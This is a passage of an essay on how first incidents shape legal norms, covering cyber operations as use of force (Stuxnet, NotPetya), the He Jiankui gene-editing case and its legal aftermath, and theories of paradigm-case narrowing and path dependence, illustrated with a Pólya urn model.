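| Netherlands | 2019 | Could be force if the financial or economic impact is very serious |
| France | 2019 | Force doesn't always require physical effects, and considerable economic damage could amount to an armed attack |
| Finland | 2020 | Undecided whether the collapse of a financial system could equal an armed attack |
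| Israel | 2020 | Relies on physical damage, injury or death, but might look at other effects later |
| Norway | 2021 | Could be force, for example sabotage of the banking system that causes widespread economic effects |

The Dutch position is a considerable step because the traditional view excludes economic pressure from "force". The government cited 2011 advice to that effect from two official advisory bodies, according to the text in the Cyber Policy Portal. The two positions can be reconciled by distinguishing economic pressure, such as an embargo, from sabotage that ruins a country's banks. But the Dutch government said only that it could not rule out the wider reading. France listed factors to consider when there is no physical damage, including whether the instigator is military, how deep the intrusion goes and what it targets. CCDCOE's *Use of force* notes that several of these factors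 also appear in the second Tallinn Manual.

These positions don't yet amount to state practice. CCDCOE found limited support up to 2020 for the claim that "force" had come to include non-destructive operations against critical infrastructure. No state that had suffered such an operation had suggested that it was a use of force.

Iran's armed forces also declared in 2020 that cyber operations count as force if they cause widespread and grave material damage. It is doubtful that the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges in one plant was "widespread", so Iran's own wording might exclude Stuxnet.

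Critics of the Tallinn threshold disagree about whether it is too high or too low. Some Western writers think it leaves out too many disruptive operations, while Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University has criticised it as too low. A low threshold makes it easier for a powerful state to justify a forceful response. The test is also difficult to apply. *Armed Attack in Cyberspace* (Oorsprong, Ducheine and Pijpers, 2021), a study of when a cyberattack would trigger the Netherlands' right of self-defence, treats the difficulty of judging scale and effects as a separate problem.

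### NotPetya

NotPetya spread from Ukraine on June 27, 2017, through an update to accounting software that many businesses there used. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not unlock them. It disabled computers at banks, ministries and companies across Ukraine, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. Outside Ukraine, the Danish shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million, and the American drug maker Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

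NotPetya caused far more financial damage than Stuxnet, but it mostly destroyed data, which does not fit well with a definition of force based on physical damage. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether destroying data in another country violates even its sovereignty, which is a lesser breach than the use of force. A victim would have a better argument that force was used under the Norwegian or Dutch position. Both governments published their positions after NotPetya, which had also shut container terminals in Rotterdam. The attack may therefore have influenced them, although neither position is based on it.

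On February 15, 2018, the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and Australia, Canada, Denmark and others made similar statements at about the same time. Russia denied responsibility. The statements were attribution in the political sense, meaning that they named who did it. A legal claim requires both attribution in the legal sense and conduct that breaks a rule.

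The statements hardly mentioned any rule. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised international consequences. "Indiscriminate" is a term from the laws of war, but the White House didn't invoke those laws, though they might well have applied because Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014. The British government came closer to a legal claim when it said that the attack showed disregard for Ukraine's sovereignty. Three months later its own attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that international law has no specific rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. On his view, disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty in this way would not by itself have broken the law.

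In October 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyberattacks "in flagrant violation of international law". Britain did not say which law Russia had broken, so nobody could use the accusation to decide whether the next attack was illegal.

Later measures against the attackers did not address whether NotPetya was a use of force. In July 2020 the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, on six people and three organisations, including the Russian military intelligence unit it held responsible for NotPetya. The EU law behind the sanctions specifies that they do not attribute an attack to a state. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of that unit with crimes under American law, including computer fraud and wire fraud, over NotPetya and other attacks. The prosecutors put the losses of three of NotPetya's victims at nearly $1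 billion.

The closest thing to a ruling on whether NotPetya was an act of war came from an insurance dispute. Merck's insurers refused to cover its NotPetya losses because its policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and on appeal in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The courts were interpreting a contract, so their decisions offer little guidance on interpreting the UN Charter.

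### Eleven operations and a rule book

Governments had avoided legal claims in other cases too. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, Efrony and Shany (2018) examined eleven cases of cyber operations to see whether states had accepted the Tallinn rules since the first manual. They compared what the victim and the suspected attacker said and did in each case with the rules. They found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules and that states' interest in promoting legal certainty was uneven. They thought states might come to favour the rules as they saw more need to respond to attacks together.

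One case concerned attacks that began in 2012 and blocked the websites of American banks. The US government quietly asked other countries for help, and in 2016 it charged seven Iranians. The attorney general promised not to let any "individual, group, or nation" sabotage American financial institutions. The response was strongly worded and named Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it relied on American criminal law.

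Efrony and Shany also cite the 2014 Senate testimony of Admiral Michael Rogers, who was about to take over US Cyber Command. He said the American criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified and that he expected other nations to define force differently. A government that keeps its criteria secret can respond to similar attacks in different ways without contradicting itself. It also avoids publicly condemning what its own hackers may be doing.

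Eleven cases are a small sample, and they come from operations that became public. Some involved theft or spying, which nobody would expect the victim to call force. The study also predates most of the national positions. Since then, governments have become much more willing to state general rules and to adopt the manuals' test of scale and effects. They have been slower to apply the rules to a particular attack. When Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack in 2022, it cut diplomatic relations, which a state may do without claiming that anyone broke the law. Albania was also one of only five NATO members with no published position by early 2026, on its own or through the EU.

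### Can accusations without law build custom?

Statements like those blaming Russia for NotPetya in February 2018 are doubtful evidence that states accept a rule as law, because governments can condemn an attack without explaining whether they consider it illegal or only harmful and embarrassing. Sanctions and expulsions of diplomats are no clearer, since states also use them against lawful conduct they dislike. Countermeasures would be better evidence, because a state that takes them must claim that the other side broke the law first.

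Repeated accusations arguably still matter. If dozens of governments condemn every attack on hospitals or power grids and penalize those responsible, states will come to expect this response, and the expectation may later become law. Reisman's "law that counts" would include the expectation even before then. Russia also denied that it was behind NotPetya and did not claim a right to carry out such attacks, which weakly supports a ban. But states also deny spying, which international law does not generally ban.

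Public accusations can therefore provide the practice needed for a customary rule, but not the acceptance that the rule is law. The national positions provide some of that acceptance, in general terms. To link the practice to the acceptance, a government would have to say that a particular attack broke a particular rule, and other governments would have to respond. A government could still do so for NotPetya, because the accusations put the facts on record. Meanwhile, states' silence on the law does not show that they consider such attacks legal, because it has obvious political explanations and fails the usual test for acquiescence.

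### Newer positions and a third manual

Of NATO's 32 members, 17 had published their own positions on how international law applies in cyberspace by early 2026, and ten more were covered only by a common declaration that the EU adopted in November 2024. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, while Estonia plans to revise its own. Kasper and Veersalu warn, according to ComplexDiscovery, that silence on an issue doesn't mean agreement. All of these governments are allies or partners, so their agreement can't show what most states accept. Five years of UN talks on computer security ended in July 2025 with governments still arguing over how international law applies, and a permanent body replaced the talks.

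Ingber (2017), in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, argues that processes like the Tallinn project push governments to take legal positions and influence which ones they take. The number of positions taken since 2019 fits this argument, though UN negotiators were also asking governments for their views. Officials writing a position can now use a handbook that draws on the experience of 77 officials from 46 states, described in the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*.

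CCDCOE began work on a third Tallinn Manual in 2021, again under Schmitt, who told the University of Reading that states were taking positions through their statements and practice. The manual does not appear to have come out yet. An update is due, since the first manual aimed to state the law as it stood in June 2012, a date Boer emphasises in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* (*lex lata* means the law as it is). The new experts will have dozens of official positions to cite, which their predecessors lacked. However, many governments took the test of scale and effects from the earlier manuals, so citing their positions in support of that test would be partly circular.

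## He Jiankui and the line against editing the human germline

When the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, scientists said within days that he had broken a rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. By contrast, the governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya seldom named a rule it had broken. The scientists had no power to punish He, and China had no criminal law written for what he had done. China and Japan have since made it punishable by prison, but governments have not written a new treaty.

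### Patients' cells and embryos

Gene editing changes a cell's DNA at a chosen place. The usual tool, CRISPR-Cas9, combines a protein that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that directs it to that place. If doctors edit a patient's somatic cells, such as blood cells, the patient's children do not inherit the change. In December 2023 American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment of this kind, for sickle cell disease. The germline consists of eggs, sperm, the cells that produce them and early embryos. A person who grows from an edited embryo may carry the change throughout the body and pass it on to children.

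*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) distinguishes two activities that older documents often call by one name. It uses "germline editing" for laboratory work on embryos or reproductive cells that will not be used to have a child, and "heritable editing" for putting an edited embryo into a uterus so that a child will be born, which is what He Jiankui did.

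### The rules before November 2018

One treaty, the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, already banned heritable editing. It came into force in 1999, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. Article 13, which the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* reproduces, allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". It makes no exception for grave disease. But only 29 states had joined by 2022, and China was not one of them. Germany and Britain also stayed out, although both ban heritable editing in their own law.

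Scientists had drawn a similar line for themselves in December 2015, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its American and British counterparts held a summit in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos but added that "the modified cells should not be used to establish a pregnancy". It called clinical use "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. Nobody had settled how safe the procedure had to be, or who could declare that society agreed. The organisers did say that no proposed use met these conditions yet, and that scientists should revisit the question regularly.

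The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) sets out China's own rules. Ethics guidelines from 2003 let researchers modify embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but prohibited implanting them in a human or an animal. Technical standards for fertility clinics also prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. The ethics guidelines contained no penalties. A clinic that broke the fertility rules faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, and the criminal code did not mention gene-edited babies.

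### The experiment

He Jiankui worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. *Making sense of it all* quotes the findings of Chinese investigators, who said that he assembled a team in June 2016 and deliberately evaded supervision. He used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. In each couple the man had HIV, which disqualified the couple from fertility treatment in China, so the team had other people take the men's blood tests. Two women became pregnant. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

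He announced the twins' birth on November 26, 2018, and presented his data two days later at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. The data alarmed geneticists. Some people are naturally resistant to HIV because they lack a particular stretch of 32 DNA letters in both copies of CCR5, but neither twin had that deletion. One of them still had an unedited copy of the gene, so she probably gained little or no protection. The edits also seemed to differ from cell to cell, a fault called mosaicism. *The first case of human genome editing* notes that the 2015 summit had warned about both mosaicism and unintended edits elsewhere in the genome.

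Even if the edits had worked, the experiment would have exposed the twins to the risks of editing for a benefit they hardly needed. The twins didn't have HIV, and clinics can prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, which the team did anyway.

### Condemnation and conviction

On the day of the announcement, more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy. On November 28 the summit's organisers called the claim "deeply disturbing" and said the procedure was irresponsible and did not conform to international norms. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) begins by recalling the 2015 test. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019.

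Professional condemnation works through things that scientists control, such as jobs, grants and publication. It can be much faster than a court, but it depends on colleagues finding out and speaking up. Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans or the pregnancy before the announcement and had not alerted the authorities. Nor did the organisers reject heritable editing for good. They found the risks too great to permit trials "at this time", but in a passage that Zou and colleagues quote, they also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. (A translational pathway is the series of steps from laboratory research to treating patients.)

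On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court said all three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain".

The court convicted the defendants of practising medicine without a licence. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that the court also condemned the editing itself, finding that they had crossed an ethical bottom line. But the conviction depended on their lack of medical qualifications, so a licensed fertility doctor who had implanted the same embryos might have escaped this charge. A similar act could have led to up to ten years in prison in Britain and up to twenty in France.

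### Heavier penalties

China closed that gap in its criminal code with an amendment that took effect on March 1, 2021. The amendment made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, as Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* explains. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment*. The crime no longer depends on whether the offender has a medical licence.

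The State Council of China's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), in force since May 1, 2026, adds administrative penalties. An institution that does clinical research on a prohibited technique faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those gains reach 1 million yuan. Those responsible can lose the right to do such research for life. However, the regulation's definition of clinical research includes editing embryos and then implanting them. The existing ban blocks such trials, but if China lifted it, a procedure for supervising them would already be partly in place.

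Japan took longer to legislate. The affair in China was a focusing event for Japanese officials, but it took progress in the laboratory to produce a law. In 2019, after the twins' birth, an expert panel called for discussion of a law, but the government did not pass one because nobody in Japan was using the technique on patients. It returned to the question because of advances in making eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025). Japan's existing guidelines banned implanting gene-edited embryos but carried no penalties, as Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025) notes. On July 17, 2026, parliament made implantation a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

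### International bodies stop short of a treaty

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee in December 2018, which published a governance framework in 2021. WHO's *Human genome editing* introduces the framework, which describes tools that governments and institutions already have, such as legislation, funding conditions and patent licences. According to Health Policy Watch, the framework also applies these tools to hypothetical cases, including a clinic that offers heritable editing in a country with little oversight. The framework is soft law, so a country that wanted to host such a clinic could ignore it.

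Some scientists wanted a firmer commitment. In 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, though not on laboratory research. In May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Governments have not agreed to either.

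The third summit, in London in March 2023, ended with a statement that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" (the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023)). According to WNYC's *Ethical concerns temper optimism about gene-editing for human diseases*, the organisers thought the techniques still made too many mistakes and that society had to debate the implications first.

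The Council of Europe re-examined Article 13 between 2020 and 2022 and left it unchanged. It clarified that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm for procreation, and that research on them is possible with approval from an ethical or regulatory body.

### Was the line there already?

Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, calls the affair a critical turning point in China's criminal regulation of gene editing. This is right about criminal law, but China's 2003 guidelines and the 2015 statement had already prohibited what He Jiankui did. His team forged ethics papers and substituted blood tests, which suggests that its members knew they were breaking rules. Zou and colleagues report that a survey of 96 countries published in 2020 found 70 with policies against heritable editing and none that allowed it. Many of those policies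 dated from before 2018.

The affair led to more serious consequences for breaking the rule, but it is less clear whether it also made the rule stricter, and the wording of later guidelines suggests that it did not. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Under China's ethical guidelines of July 2024, clinical research on it is "irresponsible and not allowed", but the guidelines also list conditions for reconsidering it that closely follow those of 2015. Zou and colleagues find the 2024 guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier Chinese policy. Zhang (2024), in *China's ethics guidelines*, counts them as at least the fourth national restatement of the ban in recent years.

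The affair therefore revealed an existing line against germline editing and led some governments to enforce it. It also gave scientists an example of an irresponsible use, which the 2015 statement had lacked. But He's experiment was so flawed that almost everyone could condemn it without deciding what a responsible use would be.

The national bans also do not prove that customary international law forbids heritable editing. They are consistent practice, but governments may have adopted them purely for ethical or medical reasons, not because they believed international law required them. If a state outside the Oviedo Convention allowed heritable editing, it would face criticism from scientists and other governments, but probably no strong legal claim.

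### What the case left open

Research on embryos in the laboratory was the main controversy before 2018. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University studied a blood disease by editing embryos that could never have developed into babies. Many Western scientists objected, but the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended the work because nobody intended a pregnancy. Opinion has since moved towards Qiu's position, and Japan's 2026 law lets basic research go ahead if scientists submit a plan and wait 60 days. But in the 2020 survey, only 11 countries clearly allowed such research, while 19 prohibited it and 56 had no clear policy.

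People could condemn He Jiankui without deciding whether mitochondrial replacement crosses the same line. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a small amount of DNA that children inherit from their mothers. To prevent some severe diseases, doctors can move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children, although nobody has edited a gene. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. China's older fertility rules prohibit nuclear transfer for reproduction, but its new criminal offence covers only edited or cloned embryos.

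The He Jiankui case did not settle whether editing could be acceptable to prevent grave disease. The strongest candidates are couples in which both partners have two copies of the gene that causes a serious disorder, so every embryo they conceive will have the disorder. Most other couples can test their embryos and implant a healthy one. In 2020 an international commission convened by the American and British academies set out how a country might move towards a first clinical use. That year the French, German and British ethics councils agreed that any acceptable use must not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society (the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Joint statement on the ethics of heritable human genome editing*). Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention still prohibits editing, even for couples whose embryos would all have a serious disorder.

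In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Both said they would begin in the laboratory. Companies with private investors depend less on grants and journals than university scientists do, so professional disapproval may restrain them less. The main legal barrier in the United States is a clause in the annual budget law that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials with edited embryos. The clause dates from 2015 and lapses unless Congress renews it.

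South Africa shows how uncertain a national ban can be. In May 2024 its health department published research ethics guidelines with conditions for heritable editing, and critics read them as permission. The National Health Act of 2003, however, prohibits manipulating the genetic material of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". Some lawyers think this provision also bans heritable editing, while others think it applies only to cloning. If it applies only to cloning, the act would not stop a South African clinic from implanting an edited embryo. Neither would the Oviedo Convention, because South Africa is not a party to it.

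## How a first case narrows a definition, and for how long

In paradigm-case narrowing, a legal term comes to cover only events that resemble the first one people applied it to. After He Jiankui's experiment, China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned embryo. The offence closely matches what he did and doesn't cover mitochondrial replacement. The 1969 oil liability convention fitted the *Torrey Canyon* so closely that it didn't cover empty tankers on their way to collect cargo. Psychologists have studied why a single example influences people's judgment so strongly, and legal theorists have asked why a definition is hard to change once chosen.

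### The core and the penumbra

H. L. A. Hart devised the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. He wrote in 1958 that a rule has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". A car is in the core, and roller skates are in the penumbra. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that nobody can separate the two without asking what the rule is for. His example was a military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. It is plainly a vehicle, but it threatens nobody's peace or safety. The American law professor Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), adds that the same rule may let in noisy or dangerous things that aren't vehicles.

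The word "vehicle" has a core meaning because people have used it for generations. An open norm may have hardly any core meaning when states adopt it, so the first incident supplies one. Events that closely resemble that incident become the easy cases, and lawyers have to argue about the others. This makes Fuller's point important, because the resemblance can depend on features unrelated to the rule's purpose. For example, it may depend on whether the ship was a tanker, although heavy fuel oil from a wrecked freighter ruins a beach just as thoroughly as a tanker's cargo does.

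### Why one vivid case misleads

In common law countries such as England and the United States, judges make much of the law by deciding disputes. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court judge, wrote in 1870 that the merit of this method is that judges decide the case first and work out the principle afterwards. Lawyers usually defend the method by saying that a real dispute shows a judge how a rule will work in practice, but Schauer thinks they may be wrong. A rule governs many future events, so whoever writes it must guess what they will be like, and a judge with one case in front of her is likely to think it typical.

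People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years, even though one recent storm is weak evidence of how likely another is.

Psychologists use "anchoring" more narrowly than lawyers might, to mean that the first value people consider pulls their later estimates towards it. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked volunteers what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Schauer cites evidence that the effect persists even when experimenters tell people to ignore the first value. So a drafter who knows that the first incident was odd may still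 expect later ones to resemble it too closely.

A judge also has to decide who wins, which draws her attention further towards the parties. Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued a newspaper over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of libel, held that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Schauer doubts that the same judges would have protected the press so strongly if the facts had been ordinary, though he doesn't claim that the rule is wrong. He says that no other country adopted it in the next forty years.

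Opinions about the people involved in a case can also distort the choice of analogy, which often decides how an old rule applies to a new technology. Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon about a man accused of posting defamatory material on the internet. Participants had to decide whether an internet bulletin board was like a newspaper. Those who had read good things about the man tended to find in his favour, and they changed their minds about the analogy to match. A government's opinion of whoever caused an incident could easily influence its choice of analogy too.

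### What drafters miss without a case

Rachlinski accepts much of this but denies that writing rules in the abstract is generally better. The US Congress wrote the racketeering law RICO to fight the mafia, but litigants later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Congress aimed the alternative minimum tax at a few wealthy people who paid no income tax, but by 2000 official forecasters expected it to reach as many as seventeen million taxpayers within a decade.

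Concrete facts can also make people reason better. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, F, 3 and 8, and people are asked to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. Fewer than a quarter correctly choose to turn over the E and the 8. About three-quarters succeed when the same puzzle is about under-age drinking in a bar. They see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and the sixteen-year-old's glass.

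The history of international rules supports Rachlinski on this point. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents relied on emergency planning zones, a test that would have missed Chernobyl. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects left unclear whether the cost of a search counts as damage, a question that became urgent when Canada had to look for pieces of Cosmos 954. Neither gap was hard to see once something had happened. Incidents are good evidence of what a draft omitted, but they are poor evidence of what the next incident will look like. Schauer's complaint is about the latter, so the two arguments are compatible.

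Scholars disagree more about whether the law recovers from a bad start. Rachlinski points out that appeal courts review trial judges, and that courts in different places try different answers. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer very persuasive about the risks but thinks he may be too harsh on the common law as a whole. Schauer anticipates the objection that later cases will correct a bad rule, arguing that the cases needed often don't reach court. If the first decision makes the outcome of a type of dispute clear, even if the decision is wrong, the side that would lose usually settles. Any case that does reach court is again a single case, which can also mislead the judge.

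International law has fewer of these safeguards. Nobody can appeal an ICJ judgment, and decades may pass before a second similar dispute reaches any tribunal. Treaty conferences that governments call because of a disaster don't avoid the problem either. Schauer concedes that legislation can suffer from the same distortion. His example is Megan's Law, which requires officials to tell communities about sex offenders. American lawmakers passed it after a man murdered a seven-year-old girl. Rachlinski agrees that after a disaster, legislatures behave much like courts.

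Schauer suggests that rule-makers should wait until they have seen several cases, or decide the first one on narrow grounds. An experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, which Rachlinski reports, shows that a second case can change how people judge the first. People who considered only a case of outrageous fraud awarded higher punitive damages than people who considered only a case of physical injury, but people who saw both awarded more for the injury. Waiting can make agreement harder, however, because the attention that makes governments willing to negotiate soon fades. Schauer also admits that lawyers may interpret all the later cases in light of the first.

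### What keeps an early reading in place

Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, distinguishes three ways in which earlier decisions shape later ones:

- In increasing returns, each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form.
- In evolutionary path dependence, the law changes in bursts, but what came before limits how far each burst can go.
- In sequencing, the order in which people consider competing options affects which one they choose.

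She argues that the common law shows all three because its courts follow precedent, and that courts should consider relaxing this practice where it is especially harmful. International judges have no duty to follow precedent, so something else must keep an early reading of an international rule in place.

A narrowed definition may last because people come to rely on it. Insurers use it to price policies, officials train with it, and drafters base other rules on it. Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for change depends largely on how many parts of the law depend on a particular approach. For example, abandoning strict liability for oil spills would require governments to rewrite several treaties.

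It is also easier and safer for a legal adviser with an afternoon to draft a protest to quote an accepted phrase than to invent one. This is more or less how the Nuremberg judges came to use Webster's words about the *Caroline*. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) describes a similar pattern in business. A standard contract term becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, partly because lawyers have learned how it works, and bias can also lead them to keep it.

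Finally, treaties are hard to renegotiate. Amending the nuclear notification treaty, for example, would take the votes of more than eighty states. A government that proposes a wider definition also invites others to reopen clauses it would rather keep.

Early cases can also limit regulators' later choices where no treaty is involved. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has developed much of American privacy policy one case at a time. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* argues that this method risks closing off policy options, because each new step has to adapt an earlier one.

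### An urn as an illustration

A model named after the mathematician George Pólya gives a rough idea of how much a first case could matter. An urn starts with one blue ball, for a narrow reading of some word, and one red ball, for a broad reading. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. Each draw represents someone applying the rule, and the colour drawn is the reading they choose. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the equivalent quantities for a legal rule.

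Before the first draw, the expected final share of blue balls is 1/2. Suppose the first draw is blue. The urn now holds two blue balls and one red, so the blue share is 2/3. At the next draw it will rise to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or fall to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so its expected value is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Every later draw also moves the share up or down but, on average, leaves it unchanged. One draw therefore raises the expected final share of the narrow reading from 1/2 to 2/3.

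*History Matters* explains that if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely, and the early draws are especially important in deciding which one results. But even after a blue first draw, blue still has a one in four chance of ending up in the minority.

If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, a blue first draw raises blue's expected final share by 2.4 percentage points, to 11/21 or about 52%. The rise in the previous example was 16.7 points. Blue's chance of ending up in the minority is now about 41%. In general, if the urn starts with *n* balls of each colour, drawing a colour first adds 1/(4*n* + 2) to that colour's expected share.

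The balls in the urn at the start represent treaties, guidelines and published legal opinions. In the model, the first famous incident has less effect on a word's meaning if lawyers have already used the word many times. Two examples offer only weak support for this. Stuxnet came after a decade of writing about computer attacks that cause physical damage, while the Trail tribunal had no international decision on air pollution to follow.

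Codifying a definition in advance also doesn't guarantee that it will be a good one. Ten balls of each colour represent a long, evenly balanced debate. If earlier texts nearly all favour the narrow reading, with ten blue balls and one red, an incident that adds a red ball lowers the expected blue share only from 10/11 to 10/12. This stability is welcome if the narrow reading was right, but it makes a wrong reading harder to correct.

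The model counts every draw equally, even though an ICJ judgment carries far more weight than a footnote. It also makes the draws random, although governments choose readings that suit them and sometimes choose one because it is better. Lawyers abandon old readings and invent new ones, as the International Law Commission did when it set the threshold for cross-border harm at "significant", but the model doesn't allow balls to be removed or a third colour added. Most importantly, an urn with thousands of balls hardly changes, while a second disaster can overturn a definition that has been stable for decades.

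### Ten incidents compared

For each of ten incidents, the table shows the number of years between the first text or reaction and a later correction. The count ends when a non-binding text is adopted, a decision is issued or a treaty enters into force. Where there has been no general correction, the number in brackets is the years elapsed up to 2026.

| Incident and starting point | Route | Feature copied from the incident | Later correction | Years |
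|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Caroline*, 1842 | Diplomatic letters | "No moment for deliberation", as in a single night's raid | No new text, but states accepted slower responses, as over the Falklands in 1982 | 140 |
| Trail Smelter, 1941 | Tribunal's award | Injury "by fumes" to another state's territory | Stockholm Declaration, 1972: environmental damage of any kind, including to the high seas | 31 |
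| Corfu Channel, 1949 | Court judgment | A state that "knowingly" allows harm | Partial: in 2007 the ICJ accepted "should have been aware", for genocide only | 58 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Silence | Free passage in orbit, with no agreed lower limit | None | Open (69) |
| *Torrey Canyon*, intervention convention, 1969 | Treaty after a disaster | Pollution by oil | Other substances | 14 |
| *Torrey Canyon*, liability convention, 1969 | Treaty after a disaster | Persistent oil from laden tankers | Some empty tankers, then other ships' fuel, then hazardous cargoes (due 2027) | 27, 39, 58 |
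| Flight 007, 1984 | Treaty amendment after a disaster | Interception of an intruding plane, with no mention of war | Partial: the ICAO Council applied the ban to an armed conflict in 2025, and Russia has appealed | 41 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaty after a disaster | A release that may reach another state | None worldwide, though the European Community added a wider trigger in 1987 | Open (40) |
| Cosmos 954, principles of 1992 | Claim under an existing treaty | Search costs, but only for nuclear power sources | None | Open (34) |
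| Stuxnet, 2013 | Expert manual | Physical damage, although this test was older | Partial: in 2019 France and the Netherlands said grave economic harm might count | 6 |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | Professional condemnation | Implanting an edited embryo, a line that scientists had drawn in 2015 | None | Open (8) |

The waits vary so much that an average would mean little. It would also be too low, because it would leave out the four incidents whose waits have not ended. The shortest wait followed a manual that bound nobody, so each government could depart from it simply by publishing its own view. The quickest treaty correction, on pollution by substances other than oil, had an unusual advantage because the conference that adopted the intervention convention in 1969 had already recognised that the convention should cover those substances.

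Whether a later change is a "correction" is also a matter of opinion, since some governments wanted the narrow definition. The delegates who negotiated the nuclear treaty knew what they were leaving out, and shipowners would have fought harder against strict liability for every ship. Bargaining explains these limits better than the availability heuristic does. The Trail tribunal wrote about fumes because that was what the governments had asked it about. It is hard to find a clear case among the ten in which drafters forgot other kinds of event because a vivid one was on their minds. The record supports the claim that narrow definitions last more strongly than the claim that psychological bias creates them.

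### The incidents that left no rule

Schauer admits that his examples may be unrepresentative, because the bias he describes could have affected his choice of them. The problem is worse for the ten incidents in the table, which were chosen because lawyers still talk about them, and lawyers mostly remember incidents that led to a rule. Bhopal is not in the table because it led to no treaty on the liability of parent companies.

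This selection makes incidents look more powerful than they are. It probably also makes narrow definitions look more durable, since few people would remember a definition that governments widened within a year.

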